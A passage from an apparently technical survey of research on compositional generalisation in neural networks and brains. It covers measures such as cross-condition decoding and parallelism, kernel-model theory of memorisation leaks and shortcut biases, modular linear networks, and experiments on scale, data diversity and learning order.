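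The parallelism score measures how similarly a change in one feature, such as colour, shifts neural activity when another feature, such as shape, varies. Suppose we draw an arrow from the activity for a blue circle to the activity for a red circle, and another from the activity for a blue square to the activity for a red square. If the arrows point in the same direction, the score is 1. If they are at right angles, as is typical of random patterns in a large group of neurons, the score is 0. When the conditions can be paired in several ways, Bernardi and colleagues use the highest score.

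Ren's second code gets the worst possible score for shape on both measures. A decoder trained to tell boxes from circles using blue objects would get every red object wrong, so its accuracy would be 0, and the two arrows point in opposite directions. A score below chance can still be evidence of structure. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a decoder trained to tell whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen scored 0.73 for the position of the prey the person had chosen, and 0.32 for the prey they hadn't. The second score means that the neurons represented left and right for the unchosen prey in roughly the opposite way to how they represented them for the person's own position.

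Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. The correct response and the reward for each image depended on the context, which switched without warning after 50 to 70 trials. After seeing one or more images in the new context, the monkeys responded with above-chance accuracy to the images they hadn't yet seen in that context.

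Just before an image appeared, all three brain areas represented the context in a way that carried over to new conditions. After it appeared, one of the prefrontal areas no longer did, although an ordinary decoder could still identify the context there with about 90% accuracy. Similarly, *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that as animals learned a task, ordinary decoding of an image's shape stayed about the same, while decoding that had to carry over to a different set of images improved.

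On trials where the monkeys made a mistake, the cross-condition score for context was lower in all three areas, by 0.07 to 0.11. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by almost as much, 0.05 to 0.07, but it was harder to estimate and its drop was not significant. In the two prefrontal areas, the two measures fell by nearly the same amount. So the data link the representation of context to correct responses, but they don't show that the cross-condition score predicts them better than ordinary decoding does. Bernardi and colleagues also didn't alter the neurons' activity, so a lapse in attention could have caused both the mistakes and the lower scores.

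They also trained a small network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. Only the two divisions the network was trained on had cross-condition scores significantly above chance, but an ordinary decoder could learn any of the 35 from the network's last hidden layer. Ordinary decoders could also learn nearly all possible divisions from the activity of the monkeys' neurons. So a representation can have components that carry over to new conditions and still contain enough information about conjunctions to support exceptions.

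Of all these measures, the cross-condition score is the closest to a test of behaviour. If a later stage of the brain or network reads out colour the same way the decoder does, and learns from the same conditions, its performance on the unseen conditions will equal the score. But many tasks require more than reading out a single component, and the next section describes a proof that even disentangled inputs aren't enough for some of them.

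### Removing part of a network

The measures above don't show whether a network uses the structure they detect. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested this by removing parts of networks. They trained image networks to find the odd one out among four pictures. In one task, three of the pictures showed a shape that was both inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth did not. A network could solve this by checking "inside" and "touching" separately, or by learning what a correct picture looks like as a whole.

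To find out which, they kept the trained weights fixed and searched for a small subset that could detect "inside" with all the others switched off. They tested this subnetwork on problems where the odd picture broke only the "inside" rule and on problems where it broke only the "touching" rule. They then removed only the subnetwork from the full network and repeated both tests. If the network handles the two subtasks separately, the subnetwork should do better on "inside" problems, and the network without it should do better on "touching" problems. If the network treats the rule as a single conjunction, performance should drop equally on both kinds of problem.

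Lepori and colleagues did the same with a small language model, using grammatical rules such as subject-verb agreement. In many cases they found the pattern they expected for separate subtasks, and in some it was very clear, but other results were mixed. For example, one image network, whose task involved both the number of shapes and whether they touched, had a compact subnetwork for touching, but counting seemed to be spread over many weights.

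The search can create the appearance of structure, because it looks for weights that do one subtask and not the other. Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated it on networks with random weights. The trained network's results differed significantly from those of the random networks in all but three of the cases they compared, and one of those three was the counting subtask just mentioned.

This is causal evidence that particular weights matter more for one subtask than for the other. It doesn't show whether the network can handle unseen combinations, which Lepori and colleagues left to future work. They do describe an earlier study that gives a reason for doubt. In it, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found separate subnetworks for addition and multiplication in a network trained on both, but on SCAN, subnetworks that solved one part of the data often didn't work on other parts. A network can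 have a separate part for a subtask without reusing it everywhere that subtask occurs.

### How far each measure can be trusted

The table compares how much each measure requires us to know beforehand with the evidence that it predicts responses to new inputs.

| Measure | What we have to specify | Relation to new inputs | Evidence from interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | Attributes and two distances | Weak for a language's inventors, stronger for new learners | Choosing the language affects new learners, but the effect depends on the task |
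| Tree reconstruction error | Components of each input and a type of rule | Moderate correlation, with many exceptions | None |
| Homomorphism error | Parts of each phrase | Strong correlation over a narrow range of accuracy | A penalty improved accuracy, for uncertain reasons |
| Cross-condition generalisation and parallelism | A set of conditions | Lower cross-condition scores when monkeys made mistakes | None |
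| Subnetwork test | Subtasks, with data that separate them | Not tested | Removing weights harms one subtask more than another |

Kharitonov and Baroni report the clearest causal result, because they changed only the language and accuracy rose from 8% to 97%. But they changed the network's input rather than its internal representations. Among measures of internal structure, the evidence for tree reconstruction error and the cross-condition score is only correlational. Homomorphism error has some causal support, and the subnetwork test has good causal support for a narrower claim about which weights a subtask depends on.

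None of the measures fully identifies the components on its own. The cross-condition score comes closest, since Bernardi and colleagues could try all 35 ways of dividing their eight conditions into two equal groups and see which ones stood out. This soon becomes impractical with more conditions. The sixteen coloured shapes can be divided in 6,435 ways, and a set of English sentences in far too many to try. In a small artificial task, the experimenter chooses the components and can check any of these measures against them.

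## What can be proved about composition in the simplest networks?

If a network is simple enough, we can prove how it will respond to an unseen combination without training it first. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) does this for kernel models, which have fixed internal features and learn only how to weight them. A neural network behaves almost like a kernel model if it is very wide or starts with large weights, because its features hardly change during training.

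### Responses as sums of values

A kernel model's response to a new input depends only on how similar the input is to each training example. The similarity K of two inputs is the dot product of their feature vectors, which means multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the products. Training gives each example *x*ᵢ a coefficient *a*ᵢ, and the response to a new input *x* is

*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ K(*x*, *x*ᵢ).

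Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. A red circle is then exactly as similar to a red square as to a blue circle, and red is no closer to orange than to blue. A representation with one unit for each colour and one for each shape meets this condition, and still does after passing through a very wide network with random weights. The assumption prevents the model from using any other similarity to generalise. If items that belong together already looked alike, a model could succeed without composing anything.

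Suppose the model has trained on some coloured shapes and we show it a red square. Let κ₀, κ₁ and κ₂ be the similarities of two objects that share no components, one component and both. The response is then the sum of four terms:

- κ₀ times the sum of all the coefficients, which is the same for every object
- (κ₁ − κ₀) times the sum of the coefficients of the red objects
- (κ₁ − κ₀) times the sum of the coefficients of the squares
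- (κ₂ − 2κ₁ + κ₀) times the coefficient of the red square itself

The second term depends only on "red" and the third only on "square". The fourth depends on the conjunction of the two, which allows the model to learn any exception, such as a special offer on red squares. But if the red square wasn't in the training set, it has no coefficient, so the fourth term is zero. For an unseen pair, the model can therefore only add a value for red to a value for square.

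The general theorem covers any number of components. The model's response to an input is a sum of values, one for each component and each conjunction of components that the input shares with some training example. For example, a model that has trained on a small red square can use a value for "red square" when it first sees a large one. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity. It restricts how the model generalises but not what it can learn, since a model with some features for whole conjunctions can fit any training set.

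### Which tasks are within reach

The model can work out additive prices for unseen examples because the correct answer is already a sum of one value per component. If the correct answer is instead the product of two hidden values, the model can memorise the training examples but can't work out the unseen ones.

Context-dependence is also within reach, provided that training includes the right pairs. Take the earlier task in which a cue determines whether colour or shape matters, with left for red or a circle and right for blue or a square. Suppose training includes every object except the blue circle, and that a positive response means left. The model has met each cue with blue things and with circles, so it can use these values:

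| Conjunction | Value |
|---|---|
| Colour cue and red | +1 |
| Colour cue and blue | −1 |
| Shape cue and circle | +1 |
| Shape cue and square | −1 |
| Everything else | 0 |

A blue circle then scores −1 with the colour cue and +1 with the shape cue, and both responses are correct.

The model cannot solve a slightly changed version of the test. Suppose two cues both mean "respond to colour", and training never combines the second cue with blue. A person who noticed that the cues were equivalent would know how to respond to that combination, but the model has no value for it and no way to use the first cue's value for blue.

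A model that responds to a pair by adding one value for the first item and one for the second can't solve transitive equivalence, even with perfectly disentangled inputs. In this task, items belong to hidden groups, such as A, B, C and D, E, F, and the model has to judge whether two items match. After learning that A matches B and B matches C, it should infer that A matches C. Suppose a positive response means a match, and training leaves out the matching pairs A–C and D–F and the mismatched pairs A–F and D–C. Both sets of pairs have A and D in first position and C and F in second, so the two matching responses must have the same total as the two mismatched ones. But the matching total has to be positive and the mismatched total negative, so no choice of values gets all four pairs right.

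A kernel model can solve transitive ordering, a task that looks almost identical. The model learns that A beats B and B beats C, and has to infer that A beats C. It can do this by giving each item a rank and subtracting the second rank from the first. Both tasks involve relations, so the limit on what kernel models can solve doesn't match a boundary between two rungs of the ladder of combination rules.

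### The memorisation leak

A kernel model can get the wrong answer even when a correct sum exists. How badly it does depends partly on how strongly its features represent single components compared with conjunctions. For two components, Lippl and Stachenfeld define the salience of each component as

S = (κ₁ − κ₀) / (κ₂ − κ₀).

S is each component's share of the representation, and the conjunction has the rest, 1 − 2S. With one unit per colour and one per shape, S is 0.5 and the conjunction has no share. A layer of random weights lowers S. In *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, Cheng and Lippl (2026) put the conjunction's share at about 0.15 for one wide layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their total input is negative. S is then about 0.43. As more of these layers are added, S approaches zero and the model turns into a lookup table.

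To see the effect on behaviour, suppose the model has to add two numbers from −4 to 4. It sees only arbitrary symbols for the numbers, so it has to learn their values from examples. The training set contains every pair in which at least one number belongs to a chosen set of *p* numbers. If the chosen numbers average zero, as the full set does, the model's answer for an unseen pair is the true sum multiplied by

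*m* = *p*S / (1 + (*p* − 2)S).

When S is 0.5, *m* is 1 and every output is correct. Now suppose S is 0.4 and the model has to add 3 and 3. If it was trained only on pairs that contain 0, *p* = 1 and *m* = 0.67, so it outputs 4.0 instead of 6. If it was trained on every pair that contains a number from −2 to 2, *p* = 5 and *m* = 0.91, so it outputs about 5.45.

The shortfall arises because gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps), when started from zero, finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Spreading a response over several weights keeps that sum small. When *p* = 1, the only training pair that starts with 3 is 3 + 0. The value for 0 stays at zero because 0 occurs equally often with positive and negative numbers. The model therefore splits the answer between the component "the first number is 3" and the conjunction "3 and 0" in proportion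 to their shares of 0.4 and 0.2, so the component gets 2 and the conjunction gets 1. In the unseen pair 3 + 3, each 3 contributes its 2, but the part stored in the conjunctions does not contribute.

Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. More training pairs reduce it because the value for 3 then helps with several pairs at once, while each conjunction helps with only one. According to the formula, it makes no difference whether the unseen numbers lie between the chosen ones or beyond them, although researchers often expect numbers beyond them to be harder.

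### The shortcut bias

Adding a correct training example can make the model's answer worse. Suppose the correct response depends only on colour and S is 0.4. A model trained on a blue circle and a red circle responds to a red square in the right direction, with S/(1 − S), or 67%, of the full strength. If we add a blue square to the training set, the strength falls to 2S²/(1 − 2S²), or 47%, assuming that objects with nothing in common have zero similarity. The only square in the training set is blue, so the model partly associates squares with the response for blue.

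The same bias can reverse a model's answers in the context task. When the blue circle is left out of training, the correct responses to the other three objects are left, left and right with the colour cue, and left, right and right with the shape cue. A model can get two thirds of these training examples right by using only the cue, answering left for "colour" and right for "shape", and it can memorise the rest as conjunctions. But the correct responses to the blue circle are right for "colour" and left for "shape", so the cue-only rule gives the wrong answer for both cues.

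Lippl and Stachenfeld's hardest version had the same proportions, with six values for each feature, three for each response. It held back all nine combinations of one feature's "right" values with the other's "left" values. Each kernel model they tried got either all or none of the held-back cases right. A model succeeded only if its representation of conjunctions of two components was strong enough relative to that of single components. This relative strength depended on the number of layers and the type of unit. When they held back only four of the nine combinations, the cue alone predicted 9/16 of the training examples, and a much wider range of models succeeded.

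They suggest that this sensitivity could explain why studies disagree about whether disentangled representations help. Two researchers could give the same disentangled input to networks of different depths and get opposite results.

### Tests in image networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld next trained three kinds of image network in the usual way, letting all the weights change. The convolutional networks received images of handwritten digits. The residual networks, whose connections can skip layers, and the vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches, received small photographs. Each input combined several images, and the researchers randomly assigned image categories to components in each of ten runs.

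On addition, all three kinds of network gave compressed answers for unseen pairs, roughly in proportion to the true sum. The compression was weaker with larger training sets, as the formula predicts. The researchers also changed the salience by moving the images apart, since a convolutional network mixes nearby parts of an image first. This reduced the compression in all three kinds of network, though only slightly in the vision transformers.

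In the context task, the networks scored better than chance on the easier versions and worse than chance on the hardest. A network that had simply failed to learn the rule would score at chance, so the below-chance score is good evidence that the networks used the shortcut. In the convolutional networks, a sum of values for components and conjunctions generally explained over 95% of the variation in responses.

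But the theory's numerical predictions were often wrong. The convolutional networks' salience changed substantially during training, so they weren't really kernel models. Networks with a higher initial salience tended to compress their answers less, but not by the amount the formula predicts. When the training set used four chosen numbers, it did matter whether the unseen numbers lay beyond them. Smaller ReLU networks trained on every pair containing −4 or 4 answered all the other pairs perfectly, although the formula predicts compressed answers. The residual networks and vision transformers hadn't fully learned their training examples, which may have affected their results.

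A harder test used 1,800 networks that other researchers had trained to form disentangled representations of simple shapes. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that shared components explained only a tenth to a half of the variation in similarity between images. Averaged over many tasks, the responses were still close to a sum of values, and none of the networks could systematically solve transitive equivalence. But salience no longer predicted the size of their errors. The theorem about sums therefore seems to apply more widely than the formula for *m*.

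### Orderings with an exception

Real rankings often contain exceptions, such as a weak team that regularly beats a strong one. Cheng and Lippl extended the theory to such exceptions. In their main example, a model learns that each of nine items beats the next, and also that the sixth beats the fourth. The fourth, fifth and sixth items then form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors, which no set of ranks can represent.

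The model combines a difference in rank with a memory of the pair for training pairs, but has only the ranks for unseen pairs. It can't learn the loop if its representation includes no conjunctions, and it memorises every pair and infers nothing if the representation is entirely conjunctive. A model between these extremes can learn the exception and still rank the other items correctly, but the exception distorts the ranks, pushing the first three items down and the last three up. If the conjunction's share of the representation is large enough, the model ranks the third item below the seventh, although the exception involved neither. A kernel model that learns an ordering without exceptions never makes such a mistake unless it represents only conjunctions.

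Cheng and Lippl found similar errors when they fine-tuned small versions of the language models Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 on invented sports results. When they trained only the readout and penalised changes to its weights more heavily, the comparison between the third and seventh items eventually became systematically wrong, as the theory predicts.

### Modules in linear networks

A kernel model's features are fixed, so it can't show whether training would separate the components. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, studied this question in linear networks, whose units output the weighted sum of their inputs. A two-layer linear network can compute only what a one-layer network can, but its layers affect each other's learning, and the first layer's features can change.

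They defined a family of datasets in which each object has *n* two-valued attributes, such as size, shape and colour, so there are 2ⁿ objects. The input lists the attributes as +1 or −1. It also contains *k* sets of identity units, with one unit per object in each set, and an active identity unit has strength *r*. The network has to output some of the attributes and the object's identity. It can compute an object's colour from the colour input, from the identity units, or from a mixture of both, but only the first method works for new objects.

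Jarvis and colleagues define systematic generalisation as finding and using a lower-rank part of the problem, where rank is the number of independent directions in the data. With three attributes there are eight objects, and the identity units make the rank of the full dataset eight, so a network has to see every object. The attributes alone have rank three, so a module that received only them could learn from three objects, as long as no two were exact opposites. Three objects chosen at random meet this condition 57% of the time. Four are enough 91% of the time, and five are always enough.

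To find out what a network learns, they split the relation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, called modes. In a network with one hidden layer and small initial weights, the strength of each mode after training time *t* is

π(*t*) = (λ/δ) / [1 − (1 − λ/(δπ₀)) exp(−2λ*t*/τ)].

Here λ measures how strongly the mode links inputs to outputs, δ measures how much the inputs vary along it, π₀ is its small initial strength, and τ sets the speed of learning. The mode's strength rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at λ/δ. It rises sooner in modes with a larger λ.

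Every mode that affects the reported attributes combines the attribute inputs with the identity units. Training strengthens each mode as a whole, so the network can't learn to read colour from the colour input without also learning to read it from the identity units. From the paper's equations, we can calculate that after training on every object, the identity units supply a fraction *kr*²/(*kr*² + 2ⁿ) of each reported attribute. For three attributes (*n* = 3) and one set of identity units (*k* = 1) of strength *r* = 2, that is 4/12, or a third. This resembles the memorisation leak, but in a network that learns its own features.

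In simulations, a network trained on three of the eight objects generalised to the other five when the data contained only attributes. When the researchers added identity units, it generalised poorly, even though the attributes were still there.

Jarvis and colleagues conclude that an ordinary linear network, in which all the units share the same layers, can't learn a fully systematic mapping for any dataset with both kinds of structure. They apply a strict standard and count any reliance on identity units as a failure. With ten attributes and one set of identity units of strength 1, the fraction after training on all the objects is only 1/1,025, so the network's errors might be too small to notice even though it fails the standard.

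They then divided the hidden layer into two modules, one for the attribute outputs and one for the identity outputs. This removed some of the interference, but the attribute module still relied on identity units if it received them as inputs. It became fully systematic only when neither its inputs nor its outputs contained identity information. To arrange this, a designer would already have to know what the components were.

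They also tried a less artificial task. A convolutional network saw three handwritten digits side by side and had to report each digit separately and also identify the whole number out of 1,000 possibilities. When both tasks shared the same layers, learning to identify whole numbers interfered with learning the digits, and the network did worse on test images. With separate layers for each task, the error on individual digits in test images was close to zero. Splitting the outputs was enough here, perhaps because the images had no extra units that directly identified each number.

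### When the network already has the combination rule

Instead of hoping that training will find the structure, we can build it in. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues worked out when this guarantees success in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023). They consider outputs of the form

*f*(*z*) = C(φ₁(*z*₁), …, φ_K(*z*_K)),

where *z*₁ to *z*_K describe the components, each φ turns one description into part of the output, and C combines the parts. In their main example, each φ draws a coloured shape on its own canvas, and C lays one canvas over the other. The network already has the correct C and has to learn only how to draw each shape.

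The proof is easiest to follow when C is addition. If we change one component and keep the other fixed, the whole change in the output comes from the component we changed. In the shop, for example, the red circle costs 1 more than the blue circle, so a red square must also cost 1 more than a blue square. If training covers every value of a component, we can trace how its contribution changes from one value to the next.

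Other combination functions can hide information. If a shape in front always covers the same part of the shape behind it, no training image shows how to draw the hidden part. The theorem therefore has several conditions:

- Every value of each component in the test also occurs in training.
- The training combinations together reveal every part of each component's contribution.
- The functions are smooth, and the training set covers small regions of combinations instead of isolated points.
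- For at least one training combination, the network's separate parts are known to be correct, and not just their combined result.

If these conditions hold and the network fits the training data perfectly, it will be right about every combination. The third condition limits the proof to properties that vary continuously, such as position and size, so the proof doesn't cover a choice between four separate colours.

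Wiedemer and colleagues tested the theorem with images that each contained two shapes. The networks received the true position, shape, size and colour of each shape and had to draw the image. The table shows how much of the variation in the images the networks reproduced. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score is worse than always drawing the average image.

| Training combinations | Network | New images of familiar combinations | All combinations |
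|---|---|---|---|
| One shape varies while the other is almost fixed | Ordinary | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| One shape varies while the other is almost fixed | Built-in C | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| The same, but with some positions missing | Built-in C | 0.954 | 0.895 |
| The two shapes are always very similar | Built-in C | 0.867 | 0.589 |
| One shape varies while the other is almost fixed | Built-in C with transparency | 0.984 | 0.979 |

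The ordinary network failed even though its inputs were perfectly disentangled. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) suggests how this can happen. Networks in that paper had to draw a blurred dot at an unseen pair of coordinates. They overlaid images they had learned for each coordinate instead of drawing one dot in the right place.

When some positions were missing, the network with the built-in rule made its extra errors at exactly those positions. When the two shapes were always similar, they overlapped so much that parts of the one behind were never visible, and the results varied greatly from run to run. In the last row, the canvases were transparent, so no training set could meet the second condition, yet the network generalised almost perfectly. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

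*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for compositional generalization, with a proof checked by the program Lean. The network's steps must follow the true structure of the task, and its representations must be as compact as possible without becoming ambiguous. The condition doesn't by itself show how to train a network that meets it.

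The training data do not always determine the answer. In the shop, the three known prices fix the price of a red square but not the value of each colour and shape, because we could add 1 to both colours and subtract 1 from both shapes without changing any price. If we knew only the prices of the red circle and blue square, the red square could cost anything. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) gives a general criterion for whether the data determine the answer when relations follow additive laws, and tests its account of learning in shallow and deep linear networks.

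### What real networks violate

| Result | What the proof assumes | How real networks differ |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of values in kernel models | Fixed features, and similarity that depends only on shared components | Features change in training, and some components resemble each other |
| Mixing in linear networks | Linear units, small initial weights and a known set of attributes | Units are nonlinear, and nobody labels the attributes |
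| Guaranteed success with a known C | The correct C, true descriptions of the components and a perfect fit | Networks often have to learn both the rule and the components, and their fit is imperfect |

Some of these differences make composition harder. In an example from Jarvis and colleagues, a module meant to recognise red may also learn to detect the Ferrari logo if many of the red things in its training images are Ferraris. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that we don't know C in advance for language. Their theorem also doesn't limit how much a small training error could grow on unseen combinations, although their networks did well without a perfect fit.

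Similarity between features, which the kernel theory deliberately rules out, can also help a network generalize. If orange resembles red, a network trained on red squares can make a reasonable guess about an orange one. Letting features change during training can help even more. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that small ReLU networks solved transitive equivalence when they started with very small weights, which allowed their features to change.

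## When do small trained networks learn to compose?

Few of the proofs in the previous section apply to networks whose features change substantially during training. To find out when such networks learn to compose, researchers train many of them on artificial tasks and vary one condition at a time.

### Scale

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built tasks out of modules, each a table of random weights. To make a task, they chose a few modules, multiplied each by a strength between 0.5 and 1, and added the results. The sum gave the weights of a small "teacher" network that turns 16 input numbers into 16 output numbers. A second network, the student, received the same inputs along with a description of the task, such as the strength of each module, and had to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Because the teacher uses ReLU units, the student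 can't just learn one response per module and add the responses.

The number of possible tasks grows very quickly. There are 560 ways to choose three of 16 modules and 906,192 ways to choose six of 32, and varying the strengths adds more tasks. The students were ordinary networks without modular parts, usually with four hidden layers of 1,024 units.

Redhardt and colleagues held back between 12.5% and 99.9% of the tasks. For a given percentage, students did better on the held-back tasks when there were more modules or when each task combined more of them. One reason is that there are then more possible tasks, so the same percentage leaves more to learn from. Holding back 99% of 1,000 tasks leaves ten, but holding back 99% of a million leaves 10,000. The number of training tasks students needed also grew, but much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Transformers needed fewer than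 ordinary networks.

Larger students also did better, as long as they had enough training tasks, even though a larger network can also memorise more. This may be because the general solution takes fewer units than memorising. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can imitate the teacher to any desired accuracy with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The main obstacle is that units add their inputs, while the teacher multiplies inputs by strengths. The proof handles this with the identity *xy* = [(*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²]/4, since a group of units can approximate a square with short straight lines. The theorem shows only that such a network exists, and whether training is guaranteed to find it is still an open question.

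The students could also handle indirect descriptions of the task. The table shows four of the six kinds that Redhardt and colleagues tried, with 16 modules and up to three per task. Scores are R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Description of the task | Reading the modules from the description | Reading the modules from the third hidden layer | Student's score on held-back tasks |
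|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of each module | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Instruction in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Strengths scrambled by another network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Examples of inputs and outputs | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The middle columns come from linear decoders, which can only take weighted sums. In the last two rows, a decoder could hardly find the modules in the description but could find them in the student's hidden layer. Successful students had therefore converted the description into a form that makes the components easy to read out. Across students of different sizes, the decoder's score explained 84–93% of the variation in performance on held-out tasks. In the students that received the strengths directly and still failed, the information had faded in the deeper layers.

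Redhardt and colleagues found a weaker relation in four text-to-image models, with prompts such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". Decodability explained 49–76% of the variation in success between types of prompt. However, they recorded activity up to the last step of generation, so the decoder may partly have been reading the finished picture, which has no melon to detect if the model failed to draw one.

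Scaling failed when the training tasks covered the modules badly. If one module never appeared in training, students generally failed on tasks that included it. They also did poorly when training split the modules into two groups and never mixed them, because different sets of modules can then fit every training task equally well and still give different answers on tasks that mix the groups. Scores also dropped noticeably when some modules appeared in only one training task each, perhaps because a student can memorise a single task. Making a few modules especially common did no harm.

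### Diversity

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, distinguished the number of training images from the number of attribute combinations they showed. They trained a residual network to name two attributes of the object in an image, such as its colour and which digit it was. Each attribute had *n* possible values, and each value appeared in training with *k* values of the other attribute. For example, with three colours, three digits and *k* = 2, training covers six of the nine colour-digit combinations and the test covers the other three.

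In this basic setting, the networks were almost 100% accurate on the combinations from training, but accuracy fell by 27–95% on unseen ones. In every dataset, accuracy fell by only 3–17% on at least one attribute and by far more on the other. Accuracy on digits fell by about 78%, to roughly 22%, which is below the 33% expected from guessing among three digits. The network had probably learned that each colour rules out the digit it never appeared with in training, a shortcut like the one Lippl and Stachenfeld found in their context task.

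Uselis and colleagues then increased the number of images up to fourfold without adding combinations, and accuracy on unseen combinations still dropped by 60–80%. They used *k* = 1, which helps explain the drop. If red digits are always 1s and blue digits are always 2s, more images won't show which label refers to the colour and which to the digit.

Their evidence that diversity helps is more informative. With the number of images fixed, networks generalised better as the number of values grew. However, *k* was always *n* − 1 in this comparison, so the share of combinations in training also grew, from 67% for three values to 90% for ten. Networks also improved when *n* stayed the same and *k* increased. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that training image-generating networks on many combinations with few images of each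 worked better than training them on few combinations with many images of each.

Uselis and colleagues also examined how the networks' representations changed as training covered more of the combinations.

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of a decoder trained on all combinations | Is the representation a sum of one vector per attribute? | Network's accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
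| Up to 10% | Below 80% | No | About chance |
| 25–75% | 100% | Partly | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | 100% | Mostly | Over 90% on most datasets |

If the representation is exactly such a sum, far fewer combinations are enough. Uselis and colleagues proved that a linear classifier trained on just two combinations per value can then classify every unseen combination correctly, if the vectors are sufficiently independent. For example, we can subtract the vector for a red square from the vector for a blue square, then add the difference to the vector for a red circle to get the vector for an unseen blue circle. With only one combination per value, we couldn't make such comparisons.

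The training combinations also have to link all the values. With four colours and four shapes, we could show red and blue only as circles and squares, and green and yellow only as triangles and stars. Each value would occur in two combinations, but no combination would link the two groups. Redhardt and colleagues' student networks failed for the same reason when training never mixed two groups of modules.

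The proof doesn't show how a network comes to have this structure, and networks trained from scratch developed it only after seeing most of the combinations. Uselis and colleagues tested whether four models pretrained on large collections of images already had it. These included CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They estimated a vector for each value from two combinations and used the vectors to classify the remaining combinations. On every dataset, the best model scored above 90% on at least one attribute. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, but no model was perfect.

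With more flexible classifiers, all four pretrained models did better on unseen combinations than the network trained from scratch. They still improved as the classifiers trained on more combinations, so pretraining had not removed the need for diverse training data. The pretraining data may be part of the reason. In LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images, most adjective-noun pairs never occur, and even plausible ones such as "melted apple" are rare or missing.

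Training on more combinations of familiar values does not necessarily help a network with unfamiliar ones. Sethi and colleagues trained networks to draw circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels. The networks were 97% accurate on untrained sizes within that range but only 52% accurate outside it, and they consistently failed at 27 pixels and above. Networks trained to draw two to seven objects were right only about half the time when asked for zero, one, eight or nine. Increasing the dataset from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference to performance outside the trained range. An unfamiliar value usually affected only its own attribute, so a network that couldn't draw the requested size would still mostly get the other attributes right. The exception was position, where an unfamiliar value could also disrupt size, rotation and shape.

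### Learning order

A network that eventually composes may not do so for much of its training. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues studied this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), using small diffusion models, which generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The models had to draw an object of a given shape (circle or triangle), size (large or small) and colour (red or blue). The training set contained large red circles, small red circles, large blue circles and large red triangles. Of the four kinds of object left out, three are one change away from the nearest training object, and the small blue triangle is two changes away.

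The models learned the training objects first, then the objects one change away from them, and finally the small blue triangle. Shapes and sizes were roughly right by the fourth pass through the data, but up to about the tenth pass, the models drew most objects in red, the most common colour. Around the 20th pass, they began to use blue for the objects one change away. They started drawing the small triangle in blue only around the 40th pass, and the change was sudden.

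Okawa and colleagues explain the sudden change by pointing out that a drawing is correct only if every attribute is correct. If the attributes are independent, the accuracy of the whole drawing is the product of their accuracies. The table shows this product for an object with four attributes.

| Accuracy on each attribute | Average accuracy | Accuracy on all four at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
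| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

As accuracy on each attribute rises from 0.5 to 0.9, accuracy on the whole object rises more than tenfold. Someone who tracked only whole-object accuracy would see almost no progress for a long time and then rapid progress, even if the network had been improving steadily. Okawa and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain why some abilities seem to appear abruptly as networks get larger.

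In their own experiment, though, multiplication only partly explains the late jump. The models learned shape and size early, so by the end, accuracy on the whole object depended almost entirely on colour, and the jump mostly reflects how they learned colour. Multiplication explains why accuracy on the whole object stayed so low until then, even though the models were already good at shape and size.

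Okawa and colleagues also offer a simple model of how long composition takes. Suppose a network has a probability *p* of acquiring each skill at every step and never forgets one. The probability that it has all *n* skills after *t* steps is

P = (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.05, P reaches 0.9 after 45 steps with one skill, 72 with four and 98 with 16. Each fourfold increase in the number of skills adds only about 27 steps, so a network that keeps learning basic skills could soon be able to combine a great many. But this assumes that networks learn each skill independently and that knowing the skills is enough to combine them, which the experiments on unseen combinations give us reason to doubt.

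In another experiment by Okawa and colleagues, the only small objects in training were blue triangles. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. Further training on examples of the missing kinds didn't fix the problem, and in some cases it overwrote what the model had already learned.

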